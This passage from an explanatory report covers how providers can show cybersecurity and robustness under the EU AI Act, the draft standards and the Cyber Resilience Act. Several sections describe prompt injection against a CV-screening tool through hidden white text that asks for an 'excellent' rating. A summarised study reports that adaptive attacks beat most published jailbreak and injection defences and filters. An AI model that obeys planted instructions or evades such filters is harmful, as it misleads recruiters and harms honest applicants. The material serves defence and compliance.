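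Neither document gives a presumption of conformity, because the Official Journal cites neither under the AI Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that ISO/IEC 27090 contains no testable "shall" requirements, so providers can't show conformity with it as they could with prEN 18282. The paper also found no published comparison that matches up the requirements of all three documents. A company that sells both inside and outside the EU has to work out for itself which tests it can reuse.

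A provider that has to start work before prEN 18282 is final should probably use ISO/IEC 27090 to find threats and ETSI's standard as a checklist, then arrange the resulting file under the headings of clause 12. Much of that work should remain useful even if the final standard differs from the draft.

### What others have said about the draft

Very little criticism of the draft is public. BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, the British page for commenting on it, showed no comments in July 2026. Lithuania's national page showed none in June, during a public comment period on the CEN and CENELEC draft that ran from 15 May to 14 July. Danish Standards' *Public Enquiry Seminar* announces a webinar on the draft and how to comment on it, offered by the body that runs the working group's secretariat.

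People may have objected despite these zeros, because BSI also accepts comments by email. The quality management draft drew many comments in its own enquiry. An outsider can't tell whether anyone has raised the problem with "small perturbation" or whether the committee intends to correct it.

The most detailed public commentary is in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, which appeared in April 2026, shortly before the enquiry draft. It focuses on agents and on *least privilege*, the practice of giving a program only the permissions it needs. It reports that prEN 18282 uses the example of an agent that summarises emails. Such an agent needs to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything, so the provider should leave those functions out of its connection to the mail system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that telling the model not to delete files is not a security control, because an attacker's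 instructions may override it. The table of contents of the May draft has no heading on permissions, so if the example is still there, it is probably in clause 10.6 or Annex A.

Restricting permissions also produces unusually good evidence. An assessor can check in a few minutes whether a CV tool can send emails, and the answer doesn't depend on how an attack is worded. A filter for hidden text doesn't offer that certainty, since the next wording may get through. However, least privilege can't solve the CV tool's main problem. The tool has to read and score CVs, and that is all the access an applicant needs to attack it with hidden white text.

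## Does meeting the Cyber Resilience Act also satisfy Article 15?

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware that can connect to a device or a network. The manufacturer must assess the product's cybersecurity risks, meet a list of essential requirements and handle vulnerabilities for a support period of normally at least five years. Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027, but the duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents began on 11 September 2026, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance.

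CV-screening software that an employer installs on its own computers is both a product with digital elements and a high-risk AI system. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, its provider can use compliance with that law to satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but must also show that the software reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover many high-risk systems, so their providers can't use this rule.

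### Three conditions, one of them nearly circular

Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024) reproduces the rule. Authorities must treat a system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if:

- the product meets Part I of the Cyber Resilience Act's own Annex I, which covers properties such as protection against unauthorised access;
- the manufacturer's processes meet Part II of that annex, which covers finding and fixing vulnerabilities;
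- the declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act demonstrates "the achievement of the level of cybersecurity protection required under Article 15".

The rule does not extend to accuracy or robustness. Even if the declaration covers applicants who try to deceive the CV tool, the provider must separately show how well the tool ranks honest CVs and how well it handles unfamiliar ones.

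The third condition is awkward because, read strictly, it means that a provider complies with Article 15 if it shows it has reached the level Article 15 requires, which would save it very little work. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) states the rule with only the first two conditions and concludes that the Cyber Resilience Act gives technical content to the AI Act's open term "cybersecurity". That reading would be convenient for providers, but it gives the third condition no effect.

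A better reading is that the first two conditions cover general security and the third requires the provider to check whether that was enough for an AI system. A declaration of conformity is usually a page or two long, so the evidence would have to be in the supporting technical documentation.

The Cyber Resilience Act also leaves unclear whether a declaration that meets only some of Article 15's requirements counts for those it meets. Recital 51 applies the rule "in so far as" the declaration covers the requirements, so a declaration that dealt with stolen passwords but not poisoned training data would count for the passwords. Article 12 of the same Act doesn't contain those words. The recital's version seems more sensible, since otherwise a provider would lose the whole benefit over a single gap.

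### Do general security requirements reach attacks on AI?

A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) describes the essential requirements as "objective-oriented and technology-neutral". The requirements include secure default settings, security updates, confidentiality of data and a limited attack surface, but none of them names data poisoning or adversarial examples. A CV tool could have strong encryption, careful access controls and up-to-date software and still follow an instruction written in white text on a CV.

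Two of the general requirements might still cover the white text. One requires products to protect data, commands and programs against manipulation that the user has not authorised. The recruiter didn't authorise the hidden instruction, so there is a decent argument that a product that follows it breaches this requirement. The other bars products from going on sale with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Prompt injection is a known vulnerability of language models, so a literal reading could keep nearly every product built on one off the market. Authorities are unlikely to read it that way, because the requirement depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment.

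The Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026 is fairly strict about that assessment. As Orrick summarises it, a manufacturer may not judge its remaining risks by its own risk tolerance, its commercial strategy or cost. If the available measures can't deal with a risk adequately, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For example, a provider might have to change a CV tool that automatically rejects people into one that only suggests an order for reading the applications. The draft AI cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, seems to give providers more freedom to set their own limit. But the guidance isn't binding, and it doesn't give a number either.

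Under Recital 51 of the Cyber Resilience Act, the risk assessment for a high-risk AI product should consider attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the system's use, behaviour or performance, including through data poisoning and adversarial attacks. It should also consider fundamental rights where relevant. Recital 77 of the AI Act has almost the same wording.

These passages are recitals, so they alone would not oblige anyone to test for poisoned data. But the third condition of Article 12 is binding, and Article 15 lists the attacks. A provider that relied on the Cyber Resilience Act and wrote nothing about attacks on its model would therefore have a weak case.

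### Where conventional security ends

Article 15 also covers conventional cybersecurity, which prEN 18282 leaves to other rules. Even after prEN 18282 is cited in the Official Journal, the presumption of conformity for a provider that follows it may therefore cover protection against attacks on the model but not, for example, the security of a database. The provider could use evidence prepared for the Cyber Resilience Act to show that it meets Article 15's requirements on conventional cybersecurity.

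The same attack can call for both kinds of evidence or only one, depending on how it was carried out. Suppose someone adds doctored records to the CV tool's training data. If the attacker got in with a stolen password, the provider needs conventional evidence on how it protects accounts and logs changes, and AI-specific evidence on how much such records would change the rankings. If the records came in through an ordinary feed of hiring results, there was no break-in, and only the AI-specific evidence is much use.

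A provider's network engineers may leave the security of the training data to the machine-learning team, while that team assumes the network is safe. A simple precaution is to list each attack once in the risk assessment, recording how the attacker gets in alongside the effect on the model.

This also limits how much work Article 12 can save. A provider would naturally meet its third condition by following prEN 18282, but once that standard is cited, following it will give a presumption of conformity with the AI-specific part of Article 15 anyway. The main saving is probably administrative, since the provider can deal with both laws in one assessment.

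### Who checks the product

Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act's conformity assessment procedure normally covers the requirements of both laws. For the installed CV tool, that procedure is internal control. Where the AI Act requires a notified body, that body may also check compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act if its designating authority has confirmed that it meets that law's rules for notified bodies.

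Products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as "important" or "critical" are an exception. Important products include password managers, routers and smart door locks. The much shorter critical list includes smart meter gateways. If the AI Act would allow internal control for such a product, the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedure applies to that act's essential cybersecurity requirements. Internal control still covers everything else the AI Act requires.

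An example might be software that uses AI to manage the network of a major data centre and isolates equipment before a fault becomes dangerous. Network management systems are important products, and Annex III of the AI Act covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure. An outside body would generally have to examine the software's cybersecurity, but the provider could itself assess accuracy, robustness and data governance. The provider could avoid the outside examination by fully applying suitable harmonised standards, because network management systems belong to the less sensitive of the two classes of important product.

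A critical product must have a European cybersecurity certificate if the Commission has made one compulsory for its category. Otherwise it is assessed under the procedure for the more sensitive class of important products, which involves an outside check.

According to Orrick, only a product's core functionality determines whether it is important or critical. A CV tool that stores recruiters' passwords doesn't count as a password manager, so few providers of recruitment software need to worry about the exception. For the same reason, Article 12 will rarely lead to an outside examination of the systems that affect job applicants.

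### Whom the route misses

Providers that sell their systems only as online services are the largest group the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out. Software counts as a product under that law only if the user receives it, for example as a download. A CV tool that recruiters open in a browser and that runs entirely on the provider's servers will usually be outside the law, although the AI Act treats it the same as the installed version.

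The Cyber Resilience Act covers online processing as part of a product if the manufacturer designed the remote software, or had someone design it on its behalf, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. An installed CV program that sends applications to the provider's own model is therefore covered together with the model. If the program instead calls another company's general-purpose model over the internet, that cloud service is probably outside the definition, because its developer designed it independently. The provider would still have to consider the risk to its own product.

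For online services, European Union recitals refer to another law, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, known as NIS2. It covers how companies of at least medium size manage security risks when they provide cloud services, including software sold as a service. Complying with NIS2 does not trigger Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act. A small firm with a browser-based CV tool may fall under neither law, and would then have to show directly that it meets all of Article 15's cybersecurity requirement.

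The route also doesn't cover the surgical robot, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, as the law firm Steptoe (2026) notes. It doesn't cover a tool that a welfare agency builds for its own use to decide on benefits either. The agency can be the provider of a high-risk system, but the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't treat software that a public administration develops exclusively for itself as being on the market.

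These exclusions are understandable in a law about products, but they make Article 12 less useful than it looks, because systems for recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking are easy to sell through a browser. Some providers might be tempted to add a small installed program just to qualify, but this is probably not worth it, since they would then take on all the duties of the Cyber Resilience Act.

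### Certification, and the 2026 amendment

Article 42 of the AI Act offers a separate route through the EU's Cybersecurity Act, Regulation (EU) 2019/881, which sets up European certification schemes. A system with a certificate or statement of conformity under one of these schemes is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate or statement covers them, if the Official Journal has published the scheme's reference for this purpose. This route could suit online services, because certification under the Cybersecurity Act is not limited to products. But it needs a scheme that tests systems against attacks on AI, and none appears to be available as of December 2026. In January 2026 the Commission proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act, partly to speed up the development of schemes.

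The Digital Omnibus added a third paragraph to Article 42. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems that meet the conditions of Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act are "deemed to comply" with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Recital 19 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that lawmakers added the paragraph only to make the existing rule easier to find, and that "the interplay between the two instruments should not be affected". To be deemed compliant, a system must still meet the nearly circular third condition.

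The new paragraph has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* (2026). It has little practical effect until the high-risk duties begin. The duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, nine days before most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies. A provider that wants to use Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act from the first day would therefore have to comply with that Act early.

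The amendment also requires the Commission to request standards that help providers comply with both the AI Act and the product laws listed in its Annex I. The Cyber Resilience Act isn't one of those laws, so the Commission doesn't have to request a joint standard for security, where one would be most useful.

### The first standards for the Cyber Resilience Act

On 18 November 2026 the standards bodies published the first standard that supports the Cyber Resilience Act. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the standard covers generic principles for managing security from a product's design to the end of its use, and more than 30 standards are in development. The announcement doesn't mention a reference in the Official Journal, so the standard probably gives no presumption of conformity yet.

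The standard is EN 40000-1-2. Its draft excludes activities specific to any category of product, according to CEN's catalogue entry, *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025). The provider of an installed CV tool can use the standard to organise the work, but is unlikely to find a test for poisoned training data in it. A companion draft, prEN 40000-1-3, covers vulnerability handling, so it is relevant to Article 12's second condition. The enquiry on that draft closed in March 2026.

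More detailed standards are coming for particular products. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) lists drafts for 17 categories, including browsers, firewalls and connected toys, with final versions expected in December 2026. None is for recruitment software or for AI systems as such. The Commission may also publish guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act fit together, which would help most by explaining what a provider must show under the third condition.

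### Which law requires which document

Article 31 of the Cyber Resilience Act calls for a single set of technical documentation for products under its Article 12, so a provider under both that law and the AI Act doesn't need two files. One declaration of conformity can cover both laws. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires a software bill of materials.

| Security document | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
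|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Risk management documents (Article 9) | Cybersecurity risk assessment (Article 13) |
| Technical documentation | Yes (Article 11 and Annex IV) | Yes (Article 31 and Annex VII) |
| Test reports | Yes, dated and signed | Yes |
| Software bill of materials | Not expressly | Yes |
| Information for users | Instructions stating the tested level of cybersecurity (Article 13) | Security information and instructions (Annex II) |
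| Declaration of conformity | Yes | Yes; it must also demonstrate Article 15's level if the provider relies on Article 12 |
| Cybersecurity certificate | Optional (Article 42) | Compulsory only for critical products for which the Commission requires one |

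## How is robustness to be shown while its standard is unwritten?

The Cyber Resilience Act does not help providers show robustness, and the robustness standard became a separate project only in August 2026. For now, providers have to choose their own tests, metrics and limits, and justify those choices in the technical documentation.

### What a robustness claim has to specify

The claim "our system is robust" is too vague to test. ISO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), the overview that opens the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks, defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which no system can do. *Lost in Vagueness* starts from a weaker definition, that a system is robust if small changes in its input leave its performance much the same. Someone still has to decide which changes count, which aspect of performance should stay stable,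 and how much it may drop.

The paper therefore divides the claim into "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", and ties both to the setting where the system will be used. The first part means choosing a metric. A filter that selects safe videos for children needs high *precision*, meaning nearly everything it lets through is safe, even if it also blocks many harmless videos. A shop that wants to spot shoplifters may care more about *recall*, the share of shoplifters the system catches, and accept some false alarms. A CV-screening tool that rejects people automatically should probably keep its recall of suitable applicants steady, because a recruiter may never see the ones it wrongly rejects.

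For the second part, the provider names the disturbances. *Lost in Vagueness* gives three things that determine which ones matter:

- the *use case*, meaning the task and the conditions in which the system performs it;
- the *data*, since images suffer from blur and bad weather while text suffers from typing errors and changes of style;
- the *model*, since different designs and training methods have different weaknesses.

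To show how much these matter, the paper compares two medical studies that used the same general kind of image-recognition network to detect disease. One team looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides and tested its model against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. The other looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, trained its model on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both measured how much worse the model became at telling ill patients from healthy ones, but a provider could hardly have used one test in place of the other.

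The comparison is a little weaker than it looks, because it reflects what two research teams chose to study, which may differ from what each system needs. Somebody could tamper with an X-ray, and a kidney cancer model will be used on patients unlike those it was trained on. The AI Act would also count the six attacks as evidence of cybersecurity, so the provider of the kidney cancer model would still have to show most of the model's robustness.

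### Proving a property, or measuring it

ISO sorts the methods into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance on a set of data, formal methods use mathematical proof, and empirical methods rely on field trials and expert judgement. Each gives only a partial indication of robustness, so evaluators usually combine them. The European standards bodies adopted ISO's overview as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). It is a technical report and sets no requirements, so it gives no presumption of conformity.

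The second part of the series, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), deals with formal methods. The developer describes the network as a mathematical function and then states a requirement precisely. For example, if the network labels a certain photograph "car", it must give the same label to every version of that photograph rotated by up to 5 degrees. Software then looks for a proof that the network meets the requirement. It may find one, find a rotation that changes the label, or reach no conclusion.

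A proof covers every input within the stated bounds, including those nobody tested. Testing can't do this in general. A colour image of only 10 by 10 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has 256<sup>300</sup> possible versions, a number with more than 700 digits.

However, a proof about one photograph doesn't extend to the next, and a proof about rotation doesn't cover blur. Some proofs hold for all valid inputs, but they require the developer to define a valid input. That is feasible for an aircraft's collision avoidance system, whose inputs have clear meanings, but much harder for the individual pixels of a photograph. Large networks are also difficult for the available software to handle. ISO singles out transformers, the design behind most large language models, as difficult to verify because they process each part of an input in relation to all the others. Formal proof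 may therefore suit a small component of a surgical robot, but is unlikely to help much with a CV tool built on a large language model.

Most providers will rely on statistical methods, the subject of the third part. ISO (2025) circulated a draft of it for comment in December 2025. ISO closed the vote on the draft in April 2026, and no final version appears to have come out since. Under the draft, the organisation that assesses a network must:

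- define the conditions in which the system is meant to work;
- set a threshold before the test and justify it;
- test each disturbance separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations;
- document how it chose or produced the test data.

The draft separates unusual conditions inside the intended range from conditions outside it. For speech recognition software made for the German spoken in Germany, background noise is inside the range and Austrian German is outside. Testing on Austrian speakers doesn't commit the provider to supporting them, but customers can learn from the results what to expect if they use the software for Austrian German.

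There are two main ways to score such a test. The first compares performance under normal and disturbed conditions. The second makes a specific change, such as swapping neighbouring letters, and counts how often the output changes when it shouldn't. The second method doesn't require knowing the right answer, which is convenient for CVs because a provider can check whether a typing error changes an applicant's score without first deciding what the score should be.

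The draft again has the weakness that the organisation sets its own limit. The organisation must take the task and good practice into account, but the draft contains no numbers. The series also covers only neural networks. ISO includes deliberate attacks under robustness, so a provider that uses the draft has to re-sort its results under the Act's separate headings of robustness and cybersecurity.

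### A worked example: 95% on sharp images, 81% on blurred ones

Suppose a surgical robot contains a classifier that labels whether each camera image shows a blood vessel. The provider tests it on 1,000 sharp images, and it gets 95% right. When the provider blurs the same images, as a fogged lens might, accuracy falls to 81%.

The provider could call this a drop of 14 percentage points, or it could say that errors nearly quadrupled, from 50 to 190. Both descriptions are correct, so the file should give both scores and let readers do the arithmetic. A fuller entry might look like this:

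| Part of the claim | What the provider could report |
|---|---|
| Performance | Share of images labelled correctly, with missed vessels and false alarms counted separately |
| Disturbance | Blur like that of a fogged lens, at three measured strengths |
| Setting | The operations the robot is sold for, with its own camera and lighting |
| Data | 1,000 images from operations not used in training, and blurred copies of them |
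| Limit | A drop of at most 10 percentage points, set before the test |
| Result | 95% on sharp images and 81% on blurred ones, so the classifier fails |
| Response | The robot stops and alerts the surgeon when it detects blur |

The same result would have passed with a limit of 15 points, so the provider also has to explain how it arrived at 10.

The most serious omission from the two percentages is the kind of error, missed vessel or false alarm. Say 200 of the 1,000 images show a vessel. The 190 errors on blurred images could consist of 10 missed vessels and 180 false alarms, or of 150 missed vessels and 40 false alarms. The classifier would score 81% in both cases, but it would miss 5% of vessels in the first and 75% in the second.

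The strength of the blur also matters. A score of 81% could be the average of 94% under light blur, 86% under moderate blur and 63% under heavy blur, and a surgeon would want to know how much lower the score is under heavy blur.

The provider could also make the problem look small by reporting only average accuracy across all images. If 5% of images in real use are blurred, overall accuracy is 94.3%, barely below the score on sharp images. But the blurred images won't be spread evenly among patients. A lens that fogs up early in an operation may stay fogged, and accuracy would then be 81% or lower for most of that patient's operation.

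How the provider produced the blur also matters. With blurred copies of the same images, only the blur differs, so it must have caused the drop. But real fog may also scatter light and reduce contrast, which simple blurring software doesn't reproduce. Images from real operations with a fogged lens would be more realistic, but those operations might have been longer or harder, which could explain some of the drop. ISO's draft allows both kinds of data, and using both seems worthwhile for a surgical robot. The provider should also state the sampling error. Neither score covers images that someone has altered on purpose.

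A score of 81% might be acceptable if the robot reliably detects the blur and hands control to the surgeon, which the draft allows as a way to achieve robustness. The provider would then have to report how often the robot detects the blur, because the patient's safety would depend more on that figure than on the 81%.

### Right on average, but not every time

A model that is right 97% of the time may be wrong on the same 3% of inputs every time, or it may occasionally be wrong on many inputs. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

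In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured how consistent leading models are. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers asked 18 models each question six times and estimated how often a model would get a whole group right if it tried each variant four times and had to answer correctly all 16 times.

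The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On the 16-try measure they averaged 86%.

Scores can fall this quickly because every answer must be correct. If a model answers a question correctly in *c* of six tries, the chance that four tries picked from those six are all correct is C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to pick four items from *n*. With five correct answers, the single-try score is 83%, but the chance of four correct answers is 5/15, or 33%. If all four variants in a group are like this, the chance that all 16 answers are correct is about 1%.

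A modest gap in average accuracy can therefore hide a large gap in consistency. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on a single try, 6.6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 97.8%. On the 16-try measure, Opus scored 63.0%, 29.4 points behind Astra at 92.4%.

A provider also can't work out consistency from average accuracy. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes entirely at random, it would answer a question correctly on all 16 tries only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better because their mistakes were concentrated on certain questions. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to questions that a model got wrong every time and half to questions that it got right only sometimes. A provider could catch some of the intermittent mistakes by running its model several times and sending disagreements to a person,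 but this wouldn't help with questions the model always gets wrong.

When one of the 12 best models made any mistake in a group of four variants, the mistakes were usually confined to one variant, so a test with a single wording could easily have missed the problem. The maker of a CV tool should probably submit the same CV several times and in several layouts. Settings also affect the results. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 80.5% to 63.1% on the 16-try measure when the researchers reduced the amount of reasoning it did before answering. If a provider lowers this setting to save money after the test, its technical documentation in effect describes a different system.

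These figures don't predict error rates in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Individual human testers weren't perfectly consistent either, answering 91% of the original questions correctly. The Act doesn't require 16 correct answers in a row, but Article 15(1) does require high-risk systems to perform "consistently". It is hard to see how a provider could show this with an average alone. A job applicant's CV is usually read only once, so a good average doesn't help someone whose CV the tool misreads.

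### Spain's interim guides

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published non-binding practical guides for the period before the standards arrive. Spain's digital ministry announced them in December 2025 (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025). They grew out of a *regulatory sandbox*, a programme in which companies try out the rules under official supervision.

The robustness guide from AESIA (2025) adopts the workflow in ISO's overview. The provider sets goals and metrics, plans and runs the tests, analyses and interprets the results, and decides whether the system is robust enough. If it isn't, the provider goes back to whichever step needs correcting. The technical documentation should state the minimum acceptable value for each metric and the ranges of input for which it holds. If the system can't maintain that minimum, the provider should supply a way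 to alert a person or shut the system down. This is more than Annex IV expressly requires.

One of the guide's examples is software that flags false police reports. The provider takes equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces 5% of the words at random with words from a general Spanish vocabulary, and checks how much the results change. The test takes little effort to run and repeat. But a random replacement can remove the one word a report depends on, so a changed result may be correct. Real reports also differ in dialect, spelling and phrasing, which random words don't imitate very well.

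A second example, on software that ranks employees for promotion, is more convincing because it starts from a likely fault. The software draws on several sources, and some employees' records may be incomplete. The provider therefore has it flag everyone with less information than average, so that staff can fill the gaps. The software also produces an alternative ranking that uses estimates of the missing information.

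The guide's list of robustness metrics consists mostly of ordinary accuracy measures, which become evidence of robustness only when a provider compares them across conditions, as with the sharp and blurred images. In its section on certifying robustness, the guide suggests ethical software licences, but these restrict what people may do with software and are not evidence of how well it works. The guide also directs readers to prEN 18229-2, the draft that used to cover robustness.

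In its companion guide on cybersecurity, AESIA (2025) tells providers to list the system's assets and the people who can reach them, identify the weaknesses of each asset, choose controls, and review those controls regularly. Its list of threats goes beyond Article 15(5), adding attacks through suppliers, attempts to overload the system, and *side-channel attacks*, in which someone infers secrets from clues such as response times or power consumption. AESIA warns that even this list isn't complete.

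The guide also calls for a "rigorous threat model", which Annex IV doesn't expressly require. At a minimum, the guide expects the technical documentation to include the security plan, the assets and people involved, and the weaknesses and controls for each main type of attack. This list doesn't include test results, so a provider that followed only the list would still need to add the reports required by point 2(g) of Annex IV.

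Companies outside Spain also have some reason to read the guides. According to AESIA's *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act*, the working group drawing up the Commission's own guides will use the Spanish ones as a basis.

### One general standard or one for each field?

AESIA offers providers dozens of metrics and leaves them to pick the right ones. *Lost in Vagueness* predicts the same problem with a *horizontal* standard, one that applies to AI systems in every field. A standard that has to cover both surgical robots and CV-screening tools can require "appropriate" tests but can hardly specify them, so providers could comply superficially.

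*Lost in Vagueness* cites the Commission's original request to the standards bodies in support of its position. In that request, the Commission asked for specifications for particular fields where relevant, and at least a range of technical options with guidance on applying them. The JRC, by contrast, wanted a few general requirements, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary. It also wanted those general requirements to be clear and prescriptive enough to apply to specific uses, a combination the paper considers hardly feasible.

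Its own proposal starts with a general standard that would set out shared terms, principles and the minimum evidence. Below it, standards for each field would list the disturbances that matter there, their causes and possible remedies. The standards bodies would also run a regularly updated repository of recommended tests, benchmarks and sandboxes, and providers could add new methods and experience to it. For the surgical robot, the field standard might list fogged lenses and smoke, and the repository might include a good set of test images.

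A single general standard is more efficient to develop and maintain, as the paper acknowledges. The committee has not yet finished even one. An undated notice on the standards website StandICT.eu, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, said the group was "urgently looking for experts". Separate standards for medicine, recruitment, education and credit would need several times as many experts. Products that span two fields might have to follow two lists of disturbances, and new kinds of product might not be covered by any list.

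Another weakness is that using the repository would give no presumption of conformity, because the Commission can't check and cite it again every time it changes. It could still be a useful source of methods, though companies may be reluctant to describe their failures where competitors can read them.

Finishing the general standard first seems right, given when the duties begin. It could still be precise, requiring every provider to name the performance it measures, the disturbances, the setting and a limit fixed in advance, and to report the result for each disturbance separately. The ISO draft already includes most of these requirements. The limit on how many blood vessels a surgical robot may miss when its lens fogs up would still have to come from a standard for surgical robots, written with surgeons, or from the provider.

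## Can a test report describe attacks that succeed only some of the time?

A test report can describe an attack that works only sometimes by giving the share of attempts that succeeded. But that share applies only to attacks like the ones the tester tried, and an attacker who has studied the defence may do much better. So the tester also has to state what kind of attacker they imitated and how many attempts that attacker had.

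### Why the same attack can fail once and work later

A language model produces its answer one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible continuation, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a job applicant hides white text in a CV that tells the screening tool to rate him "excellent". The hidden text might raise the probability of that rating from almost zero to 2%, with "average" at 70%. The attack will usually fail, but about one time in fifty the same file will get the applicant the rating he asked for.

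A provider can remove most of this randomness by having the software always pick the most likely continuation. This makes test results easier to reproduce, but the attack may still work for one vacancy and fail for another, because the model reads the job advertisement along with the CV. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that small changes in wording can cause large and unpredictable shifts in a model's behaviour. If the tool runs on another company's model over the internet, that company may also update the model between applications.

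A tester who tries an attack once and sees it fail has therefore learned very little, and has to repeat it.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester submits 300 CVs with hidden instructions and every attack fails. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. All 300 attempts would fail 74% of the time if the success rate were 0.1%, but almost never if it were 5%.

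Statisticians usually rule out any rate at which the clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they can't rule out solves the equation (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

If none of *n* attacks succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 300 attempts, the bound is 0.99%. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that.

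An attack that succeeds 1% of the time is still a risk, because attackers can repeat it. The chance that 100 attempts include at least one success is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. To keep that chance to 1%, each attempt must succeed no more than about 0.01% of the time. The provider would need about 30,000 test attempts without a success to show this.

| Attempts in the test, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 later attempts, at that rate |
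|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1.0% |

The last column matters more when a single success can do more harm. If 100 applicants a year hide instructions in their CVs and 1% of the attempts work, one applicant a year on average gets an undeserved rating. That is unfair to whoever loses the interview, but the damage is limited. For an agent with access to a company's email, one success may be enough to leak the whole inbox, so the chance of at least one success is the most important figure.

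Repeating a test many times need not be expensive if software runs the attacks. If reading a CV costs the provider one cent, 30,000 automated attempts cost about €300. A provider could not repeat a test with human attackers that many times.

Independence between test runs is the harder condition to meet. A provider that submits the same CV 30,000 times learns a lot about how the system handles that CV, but almost nothing about how it would handle another applicant's wording. Ten runs each of 30 different instructions also provide less information than one run each of 300, because runs of the same instruction tend to succeed or fail together.

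If some attempts succeed, the number of attempts still matters. A provider that reports a 3% success rate might have seen 3 successes in 100 attempts or 30 in 1,000. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.6% to 8.5% in the smaller test and 2.0% to 4.3% in the larger one. The file should therefore give the number of successes and the number of attempts.

### An attacker who doesn't choose at random

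The formula assumes that future attacks will come from the same pool as the tested ones. This is reasonable for accidental problems such as mud on a camera lens, but not for an *adaptive attacker*, who studies a defence and changes the attack in response.

If one wording in 10,000 fools a CV-screening tool every time and the rest never do, a test of 300 randomly chosen wordings will find no successful attack 97% of the time. The provider will then report an upper bound of 1% on the success rate, which is correct because the true rate for random wordings is 0.01%. But an applicant who finds the one wording that works will succeed every time, and so will anyone they share it with.

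Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, measured how much more often attacks succeed when they are adapted to the defence. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and *jailbreaks*, in which a user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, using either fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. The researchers instead used software that kept revising its attacks in response to the results, and chose the approach most likely to work against each defence. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

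Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two of them make it clearer to the model which request comes from the user. Attacks from a fixed list succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. For a model with extra training against known attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four separate filters that check the input for attacks, three let through more than 90% of attacks and the fourth let through 71%.

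Knowing how a defence worked also helped the attacker. One defence runs the model twice and compares what it does each time. The automated attacker beat this defence 76% of the time without knowing how it worked, and 95% of the time with full details.

On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human participants succeeded in all of them. A provider therefore can't rely on automated tests alone to find every weakness. The result doesn't show that a typical person is a stronger attacker than the software, because it compares one program with hundreds of people.

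These figures don't predict how an ordinary product will fare. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how hard it was to break. In the filter tests, the attacker also saw the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which is far more feedback than a job applicant gets. But someone who subscribes to the same CV tool could run unlimited tests and pass the results to applicants. The provider should probably assume that at least one attacker can do this.

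### One competition, three success rates

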